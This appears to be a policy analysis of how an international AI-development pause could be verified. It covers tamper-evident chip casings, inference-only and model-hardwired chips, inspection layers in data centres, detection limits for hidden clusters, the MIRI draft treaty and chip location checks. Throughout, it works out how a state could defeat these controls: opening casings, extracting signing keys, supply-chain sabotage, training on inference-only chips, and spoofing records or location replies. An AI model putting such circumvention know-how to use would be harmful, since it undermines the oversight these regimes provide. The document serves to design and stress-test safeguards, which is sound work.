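Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best enclosures available now, but they argue that a flexHEG is secure enough if breaking it isn't worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. This is a much lower standard than the memo's requirement that there be no technically viable way around the check. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying it made cheating less worthwhile without perfect verification. That is an unfortunate example, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty.

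Ansari makes a better argument, based on scale. A state's laboratories can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but he thinks doing this to thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible. He therefore wants casings that make cheating too expensive for companies and leave evidence when a state cheats.

The argument depends on how long each casing takes to open, and Petrie and Aarne say the cost per device is hard to estimate. Suppose a state has 200,000 sealed chips and wants to complete the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the first section. The chips would finish in about 17 days if they had no casings. Because they are sealed, 50 teams work around the clock to free them, and each chip starts training as soon as it is free.

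| Time to open a casing | Chips in each casing | Chips freed per day | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, with half the chips ruined | 1 | 25 | About 17 months |
| One day | 1 | 50 | About a year |
| One hour | 1 | 1,200 | About 11 weeks |
| One day | 72 | 3,600 | About 6 weeks |

A casing that takes a day to open gives the other states about a year to respond. Most of that time is lost if the teams learn to open a casing in an hour, or if manufacturers seal whole racks, which Petrie and Aarne expect to be quicker to design and deploy. The state could also develop its technique in secret on a few chips it had reported as broken before it opened the rest. If it found a flaw in the guarantee processor's software, it might free all its chips without opening any casings.

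As long as the state wants to appear compliant, opening many casings is risky. If it has opened 20,000 of its 200,000 casings and inspectors examine 50 at random, they have a 99.5 per cent chance of picking at least one opened casing. They still have to recognise the damage and arrive in time. If the casings are tamper-evident but take a technician only an hour each to open, 1,000 technicians could free all 200,000 chips in a little over eight days, and the state could finish the training run about three weeks after they started. Inspectors who came every three months might not find the broken seals until the model was complete. Detection would be enough for a pause only with continuous monitoring, such as cameras the owner can't fool, or with casings that take much longer to open.

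An owner who extracted the key from just one device might use it to sign a false history for a partly trained model, and the other devices would then accept the model as new. The same 50 inspections would have only a one in 4,000 chance of including that device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop. Rules could also require several devices to sign each history, so that an owner would have to steal more keys.

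If a state leaves the agreement openly, the others learn nothing new from evidence of tampering. They then need casings that delay the state or destroy its chips. How much delay they need depends on how quickly they can respond, for example by resuming their own training. If they could do that within a month, even the six-week case in the table might be enough to deter the state from leaving. If they first had to build new data centres, a year's delay might be too short.

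Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. A weakness added during design, packaging or manufacture could reach every device in a production run, so the owner wouldn't have to open them one at a time. Petrie and Aarne add that a state might help design the enclosure and deliberately leave a weakness it knows how to exploit. Every device would have the flaw, so inspectors would need to examine only one to find it, but they would have to recognise it in a design their opponent had helped create.

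## A pause built on inference-only chips

A flexHEG contains a chip that can train frontier models and a lock that stops it from doing so, so its owner has a lot to gain from breaking the lock. An inference-only chip instead has circuits that are bad at training. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", a long pause based on such chips. Holliday and the Berkeley statistician William Fithian explained the proposal in their interview with Nautilus and, with the economist Barry Eichengreen, summarised it in an article in Mint.

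### Ten years without new training chips

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing. Factories switch from making training-capable chips to making inference-only ones. Meanwhile, governments register the existing chips and check that nobody uses them to train new frontier models. Owners retire the old chips as the new ones arrive. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of their article, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

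Governments could instead forbid frontier training and let factories keep making chips as before. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the stock of chips would still grow while everyone obeyed, so a state that later cheated could catch up with the frontier sooner. Suppose a state has 2 million chips as fast as an H100 and could secretly divert 5 per cent of them. Those 100,000 chips would finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the first section in 35 days. If the stock doubled every year, after three years 5 per cent would be 800,000 chips, which would finish the run in a little over four days. In a hardwired pause, new chips increase the supply of inference, but the stock that a cheating state could train on shrinks.

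### What training needs that inference doesn't

A model might have one parameter, 3, which it multiplies by its input. Given the input 2, it outputs 6. Inference is then finished, and the chip can discard the 2. In training, the chip has to store the input. If the correct output is 10, the error is 6 − 10 = −4, which the chip multiplies by the stored 2 to get −8. The minus sign means that a larger parameter would reduce the error. The chip raises the parameter by a tenth of 8, to 3.8, and the same input now gives 7.6.

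In a large network, this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because, for each layer, the chip has to calculate both how to change the layer's parameters and what error to send back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6 × N FLOP per token, compared with about 2 × N for inference.

Training also needs more memory. The chips must store each layer's inputs until the backward pass reaches that layer, and common training methods also store running averages of past corrections to every parameter. These methods typically use about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, not counting the stored inputs. Running the finished model takes only 2 terabytes, or half a terabyte if the developer rounds each parameter to four bits.

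The chips in a training run also have to stay synchronized. If the run from the first section updates the model after every 10 million tokens, its 100,000 chips do so about every 1.5 seconds, two million times in all. Each time, they have to combine their corrections for a trillion parameters. In inference, a group of chips that holds one copy of the model can answer questions without exchanging data with other groups.

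Holliday says the new chips would restrict the operations that training needs. A designer might fix the order of operations so that data can only move forward, leave too little memory for the inputs that training has to store, or slow the connections outside a small group of chips. Coarse arithmetic would also hinder training. If a chip can store parameters only in steps of 0.1, a correction of 0.001 is lost to rounding, though a finished model may still work well with rounded parameters.

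However, the backward pass consists mostly of the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass, so a programmable chip can often do both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a blog post about using Amazon's Inferentia, an inference chip, for training. The paper rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible and one to four years away, and warns that people would put substantial effort into overcoming the chips' limitations. A developer could also train a model without the backward pass, by changing the parameters slightly at random and keeping the changes that improve the model's score. This normally wastes an enormous amount of computation for a very large model, but an owner of millions of inference-only chips would have good reason to improve the method.

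Whether inference-only chips are impractical for training therefore depends on how many someone has. If each chip trained a hundred times more slowly than an H100, a million of them would need about 350 days for the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. Ten million would need 35 days, if the connections between them could handle the traffic. Factories would be making these chips for ten years, so a design that looked safe at first might become unsafe as the chips accumulated.

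Chipmakers already build special hardware for inference, but they design it to be fast and don't try to make it bad at training. Memory speed usually limits how fast a model generates an answer, as AI Central's *Cerebras* explains. Reading the user's prompt is more like the forward pass in training, since the chip processes many tokens at once. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes several recent systems that split these two jobs between different chips. AMD and Cerebras, for example, use AMD's general-purpose AI chips to read the prompt and Cerebras's giant chip to write the answer. Both types can also train models, so a hardwired pause would need replacements for both.

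### Chips with one model built in

The strictest version builds the parameters of an approved model into the chip's circuits. The Toronto company Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas claims that its chip, the HC1, produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, compared with roughly 1,900 on Cerebras's chip. Nobody had published an independent test when AI Central wrote about it. The HC1 is fast because it doesn't have to fetch the parameters from memory, and an owner can't overwrite them because they are fixed in the circuits.

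A frontier model would need many such chips. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters on 815 square millimetres of silicon, which is close to the largest chip that standard lithography can print. At that density, a trillion parameters would take about 125 chips.

The HC1 also has some ordinary memory that can hold adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that adjust the model's behaviour. Somebody could use other hardware to train an adapter that removes the model's safeguards, then load it onto the chip. An adapter is unlikely to turn an old model into a frontier model, but it could make the chip behave differently from the built-in model that was approved. Removing support for adapters would solve this, but then nobody could correct a dangerous flaw in the model without replacing the chips.

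These chips are currently a commercial gamble, because a better model may come out within months. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* think the chips suit only stable, high-volume work. Taalas can switch to an updated model by changing two metal layers of the design, but this doesn't help customers who already have the old chip. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause would make the chips more attractive, since nobody would be training a better frontier model.

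### When training consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning weakens the separation between the two types of chip. Suppose a laboratory has its model make ten attempts at every problem and trains it only on the best one. The attempts take 20 × N FLOP for each token that the laboratory keeps, and training on that token takes 6 × N, so more than three quarters of the computation is inference. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* criticises American export controls for adapting too slowly now that inference has become central to training.

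If the whole job takes 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 75 days to do it alone. If inference-only chips produce the attempts, the hidden cluster only has to do the training, which takes about 17 days.

To help in this way, the inference-only chips must be able to load each new version of the model. A chip with built-in parameters can't, although it might accept an adapter. Chips that run only approved models, as Holliday suggests, would reject the new versions. But this restriction requires a signature check, so somebody has to hold the keys, and the chip's owner could try to break the check.

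Even an approved, unaltered model could write millions of worked solutions for a cheat to use as training data on hidden chips. Holliday says that inference-only chips would rule out recursive self-improvement through training, whether people or an AI model ran the training. Existing models could still improve in other ways. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes inference as increasingly important to AI progress in its own right. A model often gives better answers with more computation per question, and a hardwired pause would make that computation cheaper.

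### The supply chain

Fithian argues that a few governments could stop the production of training-capable chips because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen and colleagues. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for its mirrors. High-purity quartz and refined rare earths also come from only a few places.

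More bottlenecks come after the printing. Most frontier chips use high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, and nearly all of it comes from three companies. Advanced packaging then joins the stacks to the processor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the timing of Nvidia's H200 shipments to China depends partly on packaging capacity that companies book long in advance. The HC1 needs neither this memory nor advanced packaging, so governments could restrict both without stopping production of chips like it.

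Lithography controls are less selective. The same machine can print training-capable chips, inference-only chips and phone processors, so inspectors would have to check what each factory was printing. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly.

China has obtained advanced chips despite existing export controls. *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory and unpackaged chips before controls took effect. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made more than three million advanced chips for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in breach of American rules. China was trying to get round those controls, whereas it would have agreed to the controls in a pause. But the numbers show how many chips a determined state might collect before an agreement began.

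Fithian answers that a cheat would need an enormous number of chips. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months at the Stargate site in Texas. Training it on a tenth as many chips would have taken at least three to five years. Eichengreen and colleagues think that training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the cheat would have to disguise the training as ordinary inference throughout. Fithian adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

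He also expects tax records to reveal most existing chips, because American businesses lose valuable deductions if they don't declare their equipment. This should work well for chips owned by companies, but a government that wanted to hide chips from a treaty partner could keep them out of its records.

### A fixed limit compared with a flexHEG

The designs differ in what their owners would have to defeat and in what anybody could change later:

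| Chip | What prevents frontier training | How an owner might get round it | What people can change after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable inference-only chip | Missing circuits, too little memory or slow connections | Find a training method that suits the chip | The model it runs, but not its physical limits |
| Inference-only chip for approved models | The same limits and a signature check | Break the check or steal a signing key, then find a training method | The list of approved models |
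| Chip with one model built in | The parameters are part of the circuit | Train an adapter elsewhere and load it | The adapter, if the chip accepts one |
| FlexHEG | Rules that the guarantee processor enforces | Open the casing, extract a key or find a flaw in the software | The rules |

A purely physical limit needs no signing keys, so no quorum could abuse them and no licence could lapse. Rival states could check the limit by taking sample chips apart and trying to train models on them. They would still have to look for a hidden training mode in the design, but they wouldn't have to trust the chip's software or keep its owner from opening it.

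The drawback is that nobody can tighten the limit once the chips are made. If researchers found an efficient way to train on inference-only chips in the fourth year of the pause, the parties would have to design another chip and replace perhaps millions of old ones. By contrast, the signers of a flexHEG ruleset might be able to block the method at the next quarterly update.

If a state openly leaves the agreement, the fixed limit gives the others more time to respond, because the state has to make and install new chips before it can train a frontier model. This delay appears only late in the pause, once the old chips are gone. But the others can't respond quickly by resuming their own training, because they have no training-capable chips either. Whoever has the best chip factories would then have a large lead.

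### What verified-AI research would lose

Much of the work on verified AI could continue on inference-only chips. Existing models could still search for proofs, draft specifications and turn old software into verified code, and an ordinary computer can check the results. Researchers could also use ordinary computers to train very small networks, such as the one Tegmark and Liu taught to add.

Researchers would find it much harder to train better AI provers, or to study how a large model's behaviour changes as it learns. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to use narrow systems trained only on mathematics and computer science, which would also need to be trained. If verified AI turns out to be a neural network that developers must train in a special way, its designers could plan the training during the pause but couldn't carry it out.

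For such work, Eichengreen and colleagues suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, open projects. A preserve with 1,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. That would be enough for many experiments on medium-sized models, but the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run would take nearly ten years. With 10,000 chips, the run would take less than a year, but the host country could seize the chips and complete a run of that size just as quickly. The parties could reduce this risk by dividing the chips among several countries.

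Researchers at a preserve might also find a much more efficient way to train models, and they would then have to publish it or keep it secret from some of the parties. Publishing it would help anyone who had hidden chips. Keeping it secret would give the researchers' own governments an advantage and give the other parties reason to suspect that the preserve was a frontier laboratory.

### Objections since October

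In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The hardwired pause partly addresses the first reason, because China would also have to stop, and it would preserve the benefits of existing models. It does not address Amodei's belief that developers can make AI safe without a pause.

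Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that belief. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and he expects that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that the two countries probably have to act together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as America needed to avoid losing.

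Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into checking that chips run only permitted models. She grants that limits on training are probably harder to verify, but they would allow some training to continue. She is writing about monitoring, but her distinction matters even more for hardware, because inspectors can change what they permit, while a country with inference-only chips can't use them to resume training when the rules allow it.

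Eichengreen and colleagues accept that cheating might be tempting, but think states would hold back because the agreement is a repeated game, in which a short-term gain can lead to larger losses later. This deterrent works only if a state that cheats successfully doesn't become too powerful to punish.

They also mention that a pause could turn today's frontier developers into privileged monopolists. Customers would depend on a few existing models for ten years, and some would have those models built into their hardware, so governments would have to regulate the developers' prices. The developers could then have a financial interest in prolonging the pause after verified AI was ready to replace their models.

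Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, though he expects that attacks on critical infrastructure could change it quickly. If governments agreed within months, they would have almost no inference-only chips to install. Until factories made enough, the pause would depend on finding the training-capable chips already in data centres and checking how their owners used them.

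## Checking a pause in data centres that already exist

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and analysed more than 20 ways to check how states use their AI chips. They focus on jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, because checks on smaller jobs would have to be more precise and would intrude on more people.

### Declared and undeclared chips

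In one proposed scheme, each party declares its large groups of chips and what it ran on them. Inspectors must then confirm that the work happened as declared, that it obeyed the rules, that the same chips did no other large job, and that the party has no large group of undeclared chips.

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and reports that it used them all month to answer customers' questions with an old model. Inspectors can repeat some of the work to confirm that the old model produced the answers. They can also use compute accounting to look for a secret training run. But neither check would reveal another 20,000 chips in a building the country never mentioned.

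Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, so a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors caught 99 per cent of cheats who used declared chips but only 30 per cent of those who used undeclared ones, cheats would use undeclared chips and seven out of ten would succeed.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort their main methods into six layers. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so using several would give some protection if one failed. For each layer, the table's last column gives an example of a failure elsewhere that the layer could make up for.

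| Layer | What it checks | What it needs | Secrets at risk | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and model behind each result | Chips that load only approved system software and show any tampering | Chip designs, which outsiders have to examine | Sensors too coarse to reveal a small job |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Logging devices on the connections between servers or chips | Models, data and code in transit | Chips that sign false records |
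| Analog sensors and re-running | Whether declared work gives the same results again, and whether power use fits it | Meters on chips or racks, and a small trusted cluster | The models, data and code that inspectors re-run | Taps that miss traffic inside a server |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about | Regular contact between employees and inspectors | Anything an employee knows | Tampering with devices, and undeclared chips |
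| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Access to employees and a narrow list of questions | Anything an employee lets slip | Employees who know of a violation but won't report it |
| National intelligence | Any violation | Existing intelligence agencies | Potentially anything, with no agreed limit | A party that refuses to cooperate |

Signed records would be the most exact evidence, because they describe the actual code and data, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to sign them. Intel counted a total of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

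Network taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate from the chips they monitor. As with flexHEGs, the parties can publish the design and take apart randomly chosen devices, which would help reassure the owner that a tap isn't also a spying device. But a tap that read all the traffic would require new hardware next to the AI chips, much as a flexHEG does. A tap farther away captures only some of the traffic, and it can't decrypt encrypted traffic unless the owner shares the key.

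Sensors expose fewer of the owner's secrets but give inspectors less information about the work. Inspectors would compare electricity use and other physical measurements with what the declared jobs should produce. They would also need to re-run some of those jobs on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that they supply and secure. The owner would control what leaves the room, so it could bring in a secret model and let out only the result of the test.

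The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. The published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 people, any of whom might have noticed a violation. Inspectors could meet employees regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. But a state could give the forbidden work to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the engineering. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a government that watches its own staff.

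Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research, a determined state could get round all the technical layers. A pause that began tomorrow would therefore have to rely mainly on people, including inspectors inside the data centres.

### Chips locked to permitted work

Signed records can't account for undeclared chips, because inspectors don't know which chips' records are missing. Baker and colleagues consider a tamper-proof chip that refuses forbidden work wherever it is. Inspectors would renew the chip's operating licence only after seeing its records, so a hidden data centre full of these chips would soon be useless.

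They conclude that locked chips would cover the gap that signed records leave, but that making them tamper-proof is a major technical challenge. Inspectors would still need other methods to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps to find older chips that have no lock. The lock would also give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down a rival's data centres.

To reduce that danger, Baker and colleagues suggest letting the owner issue its own licences from a few known chips while inspectors monitor everything those chips send. The inspectors would learn about every licensed chip but couldn't veto a licence. This seems a good compromise for states that fear sabotage, although inspectors could no longer stop a violation remotely.

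### A month in one data centre

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100s in 2,500 servers, eight per server. Its owner says it only runs finished models for customers. A month of checks might go as follows.

On the first day, inspectors count the servers, open 50 at random and compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared list. They find 40 broken chips in a storeroom and leave them on the list, so that nobody can repair them and use them elsewhere. Cameras cover the doors and loading bay for the rest of the month.

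Taps record a random sample of the traffic between servers, since constant exchanges across the building would suggest training. On day 12, the taps record heavy traffic between 100 servers. The owner explains that it was copying a new model to them. Inspectors confirm that the traffic went in one direction and stopped after an hour, which fits the explanation. If it didn't fit, inspectors following Baker and colleagues' proposal would ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and could eventually demand that the owner temporarily shut down the chips.

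The owner also keeps a record of each server's work for every hour, listing the model, the inputs and the outputs. This makes 1.8 million records in a 30-day month. Each evening, the owner gives inspectors a fingerprint of every new record, so it can't rewrite them later. At the end of the month, the inspectors choose 300 records at random. The owner brings the full records and the model to the trusted cluster, which repeats the work and compares the outputs. One eight-chip server can do this in about 12.5 days.

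Matching outputs show that the declared work is genuine, but the chips might have done undeclared work as well. If the trusted server finishes an hour's declared work in 40 minutes, the original server may have had 20 minutes for other work. Inspectors therefore compare the time and electricity the original server used with what the declared work should have needed.

The other party receives a short report that gives the number of chips declared and found, the number of records that matched, and any question the inspectors couldn't settle. It contains no customer data or model parameters. A single yes or no would protect more secrets but give a suspicious rival less reason to believe it.

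### How many records to re-run

If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors choose n at random, the chance that they choose only honest ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. Their chance of finding at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ:

| Records re-run | 5 per cent false | 1 per cent false | 0.1 per cent false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
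| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Inspectors need to sample about 3 ÷ f records for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a violation, where f is the fraction of records that would reveal one. This number hardly depends on the size of the data centre, provided the sample is a small part of the total.

Using 5 per cent of this data centre for forbidden training would give the owner about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The owner might instead use 1 per cent for five months, so that there are fewer false records to find each month. This doesn't help much, because inspectors take a new sample every month. If they re-run 100 records a month, they will have checked 500 after five months, and their chance of catching the owner is still about 99 per cent.

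These figures assume that the owner can't predict or influence the choice of records, and that every false record fails the test. But an owner might be able to fake results that pass, and Baker and colleagues say that inspectors need further tests to detect this. If 1 per cent of the records were false and re-running exposed only half of those, a sample of 100 records would have a 39 per cent chance of catching the owner, down from 63 per cent.

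The calculation also assumes that honest records always pass. Two honest runs of the same model can give slightly different answers, because chips may round or add numbers in a different order. If this made 1 per cent of honest records fail, a monthly sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms. Finally, the records have to cover all the chips. This method cannot detect a hidden data centre that has no records, however many samples the inspectors take.

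### How small a hidden data centre can be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as better algorithms reduce the computation a dangerous model needs.

They compared eight proposals, including Aguirre's plan, the layers described above and the Compute Pause Button, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Together, the proposals contain fifteen kinds of measure for controlling monitored chips, eleven for controlling new chips and eight for finding hidden chips. Aguirre's plan and the Compute Pause Button include none of the measures for finding hidden chips. Four of the proposals cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other four leave the cap unspecified.

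Koopmanschap and Barten then asked how small a data centre each measure could find if nobody was trying to hide it:

| Measure | Where it stops being reliable | Reason | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Below about 10,000 H100s | Cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel | None |
| Aerial images | Below about 10,000 H100s | Sharper pictures still show only the outside of the building | Permission to fly over |
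| Electricity records | Weak even at 10,000 H100s, and much weaker at 1,000 | Factories and other businesses also use steady power | Help from the electricity company |
| Documents, staff and informers | No fixed size | Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records | Varies |
| Signals intelligence | No estimate | Most training traffic stays inside the building | Varies |
| Vibration, noise and other ground sensors | No estimate | They can confirm a suspicion but can't search a country | Sensors near the site |

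A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on such a small building. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

If a state hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think others can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Ownership records give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could still finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the first section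 in less than four days.

The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single study of public information, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. They also observe that the search is mainly a problem at the start. If production controls keep every new chip inside the system, the hidden stock can't grow.

### Sixteen chips in the MIRI draft

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty that sets a much stricter limit on hidden chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, without monitoring. Larger clusters would have to be in declared buildings within 120 days.

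The United States and China would lead the coalition, and inspectors from both would have to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Larger runs would be illegal. Each country would update its list of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft would allow existing models to keep running. But if inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

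Scher and colleagues would bring the chips together because they don't trust today's hardware to report on itself from a distance. They call this the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the world's existing AI chips. In a shorter version of the paper for a 2026 conference, they answer the objection that newly made chips will soon outnumber the old ones. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, so a million old chips would be just as useful to a cheat even if the world had 100 million new ones. They also reject voluntary registration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding something.

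The limit of 16 chips is consistent with the cap on training. Scher and colleagues, who assume faster arithmetic than the earlier examples do, calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But at the same rate, 1,000 hidden chips would need only 12 days, and satellites probably can't find a site of that size. Scher and colleagues accept that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They propose that national authorities search sales records, question people who build data centres and investigate smuggling.

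Those methods should work reasonably well against private owners. They are much weaker if the government has hidden the chips, since it also runs the search. The draft therefore provides for foreign inspectors, intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, in which one party demands to see a suspicious site. Even so, the 16 chips that the treaty permits are far fewer than the 10,000 that outsiders can reliably find. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would be easier to check because 10,000 hidden H100s would need most of a year to reach it, but it would allow far more capable models.

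The treaty also depends on inspectors being able to tell harmless use of a model from dangerous use. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models wouldn't obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become much better at AI research since then. If a permitted model can do that research, showing that a data centre runs only old models isn't enough. Inspectors would also need to know what people are asking the models to do. The draft's separate restrictions on AI research would also have to cover this use of permitted models.

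### What inspectors can do without new hardware

Inspectors and simple devices can perform several of a flexHEG's functions in declared data centres. Records and re-run computations can show which model the chips ran, and chip accounting can show whether there was time for another job. Inspectors can approve a training run before it starts and switch off a building if its operator breaks the rules. Under the MIRI draft, they could also require slow connections between chips to make training harder.

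Checks on existing data centres can't easily replace a chip's ability to stop at the cap by itself. Re-running past work finds a violation only after it has happened. In the month before their first report, the 20,000 chips in the example could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 200,000 chips could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. For large sites, inspectors therefore need continuous readings from taps or meters, and someone ready to act on them.

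The checks also depend on the host country's consent. If a state expels the inspectors, it doesn't have to open any casings and can start training as soon as it replaces any slow connections.

Scher and colleagues recognise that keeping AI chips may leave too little time to respond to a breakout. They estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They chose to keep the chips because people would otherwise lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that strong checks and a real willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough.

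## Chip location checks as a first test of adoption

Under the MIRI draft, each country would keep a list of its AI chips and give notice before moving any. Rivals could trust such a list more easily if location checks confirmed roughly where the chips were. American politicians want these checks for a different reason, to stop smugglers taking chips to China. Verifying a chip's location requires much less of the chip than enforcing a cap on training compute, and Congress is close to passing a law on location verification. The history of these checks so far gives an early idea of how governments and companies treat rules that depend on hardware.

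### What a fast reply proves

A chip could report its position from GPS, but satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Faking a GPS signal also costs as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* by IAPS, an American think tank. IAPS prefers to time the chip's replies. The verifier places trusted computers, called landmark servers, in known locations. As in other attestation, a landmark server sends the chip a random number to sign, but it also measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

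Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply returns within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. But an owner might send the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious verifier would use the 1,500 km limit.

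Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark server. Shanghai is about 3,700 km away, and even light needs 25 milliseconds for the round trip. If a chip replies to the server within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in Shanghai. The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shanghai, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line. Chips near borders are also hard to verify. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply in under a millisecond to show that it hadn't crossed the border. IAPS gives the method's usual precision as between 10 and 1,000 km. It estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and researchers have already demonstrated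 the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Even a fast reply shows only that something with the chip's key is nearby. If smugglers extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the replies while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a key. This method was up to 100 per cent accurate, but only in small tests. Chips also can't reply while packed in a shipping crate. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using timed replies as a first check and following up with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

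A location check can confirm where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, a company can use chips abroad without importing any. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips' reply times will look normal whether the company is using them to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions.

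A pause poses a further difficulty, because a state that cheated would probably do so on its own territory. Its rivals would have to distinguish a declared data centre from a hidden one in the same city, but every tenth of a millisecond of delay in a chip's reply adds 15 km to its possible distance. Timed replies could therefore show only that the listed chips were still in the region, and inspectors would have to confirm that they were in the right building.

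### How Congress weakened the requirement

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place, reached the wrong user or been tampered with.

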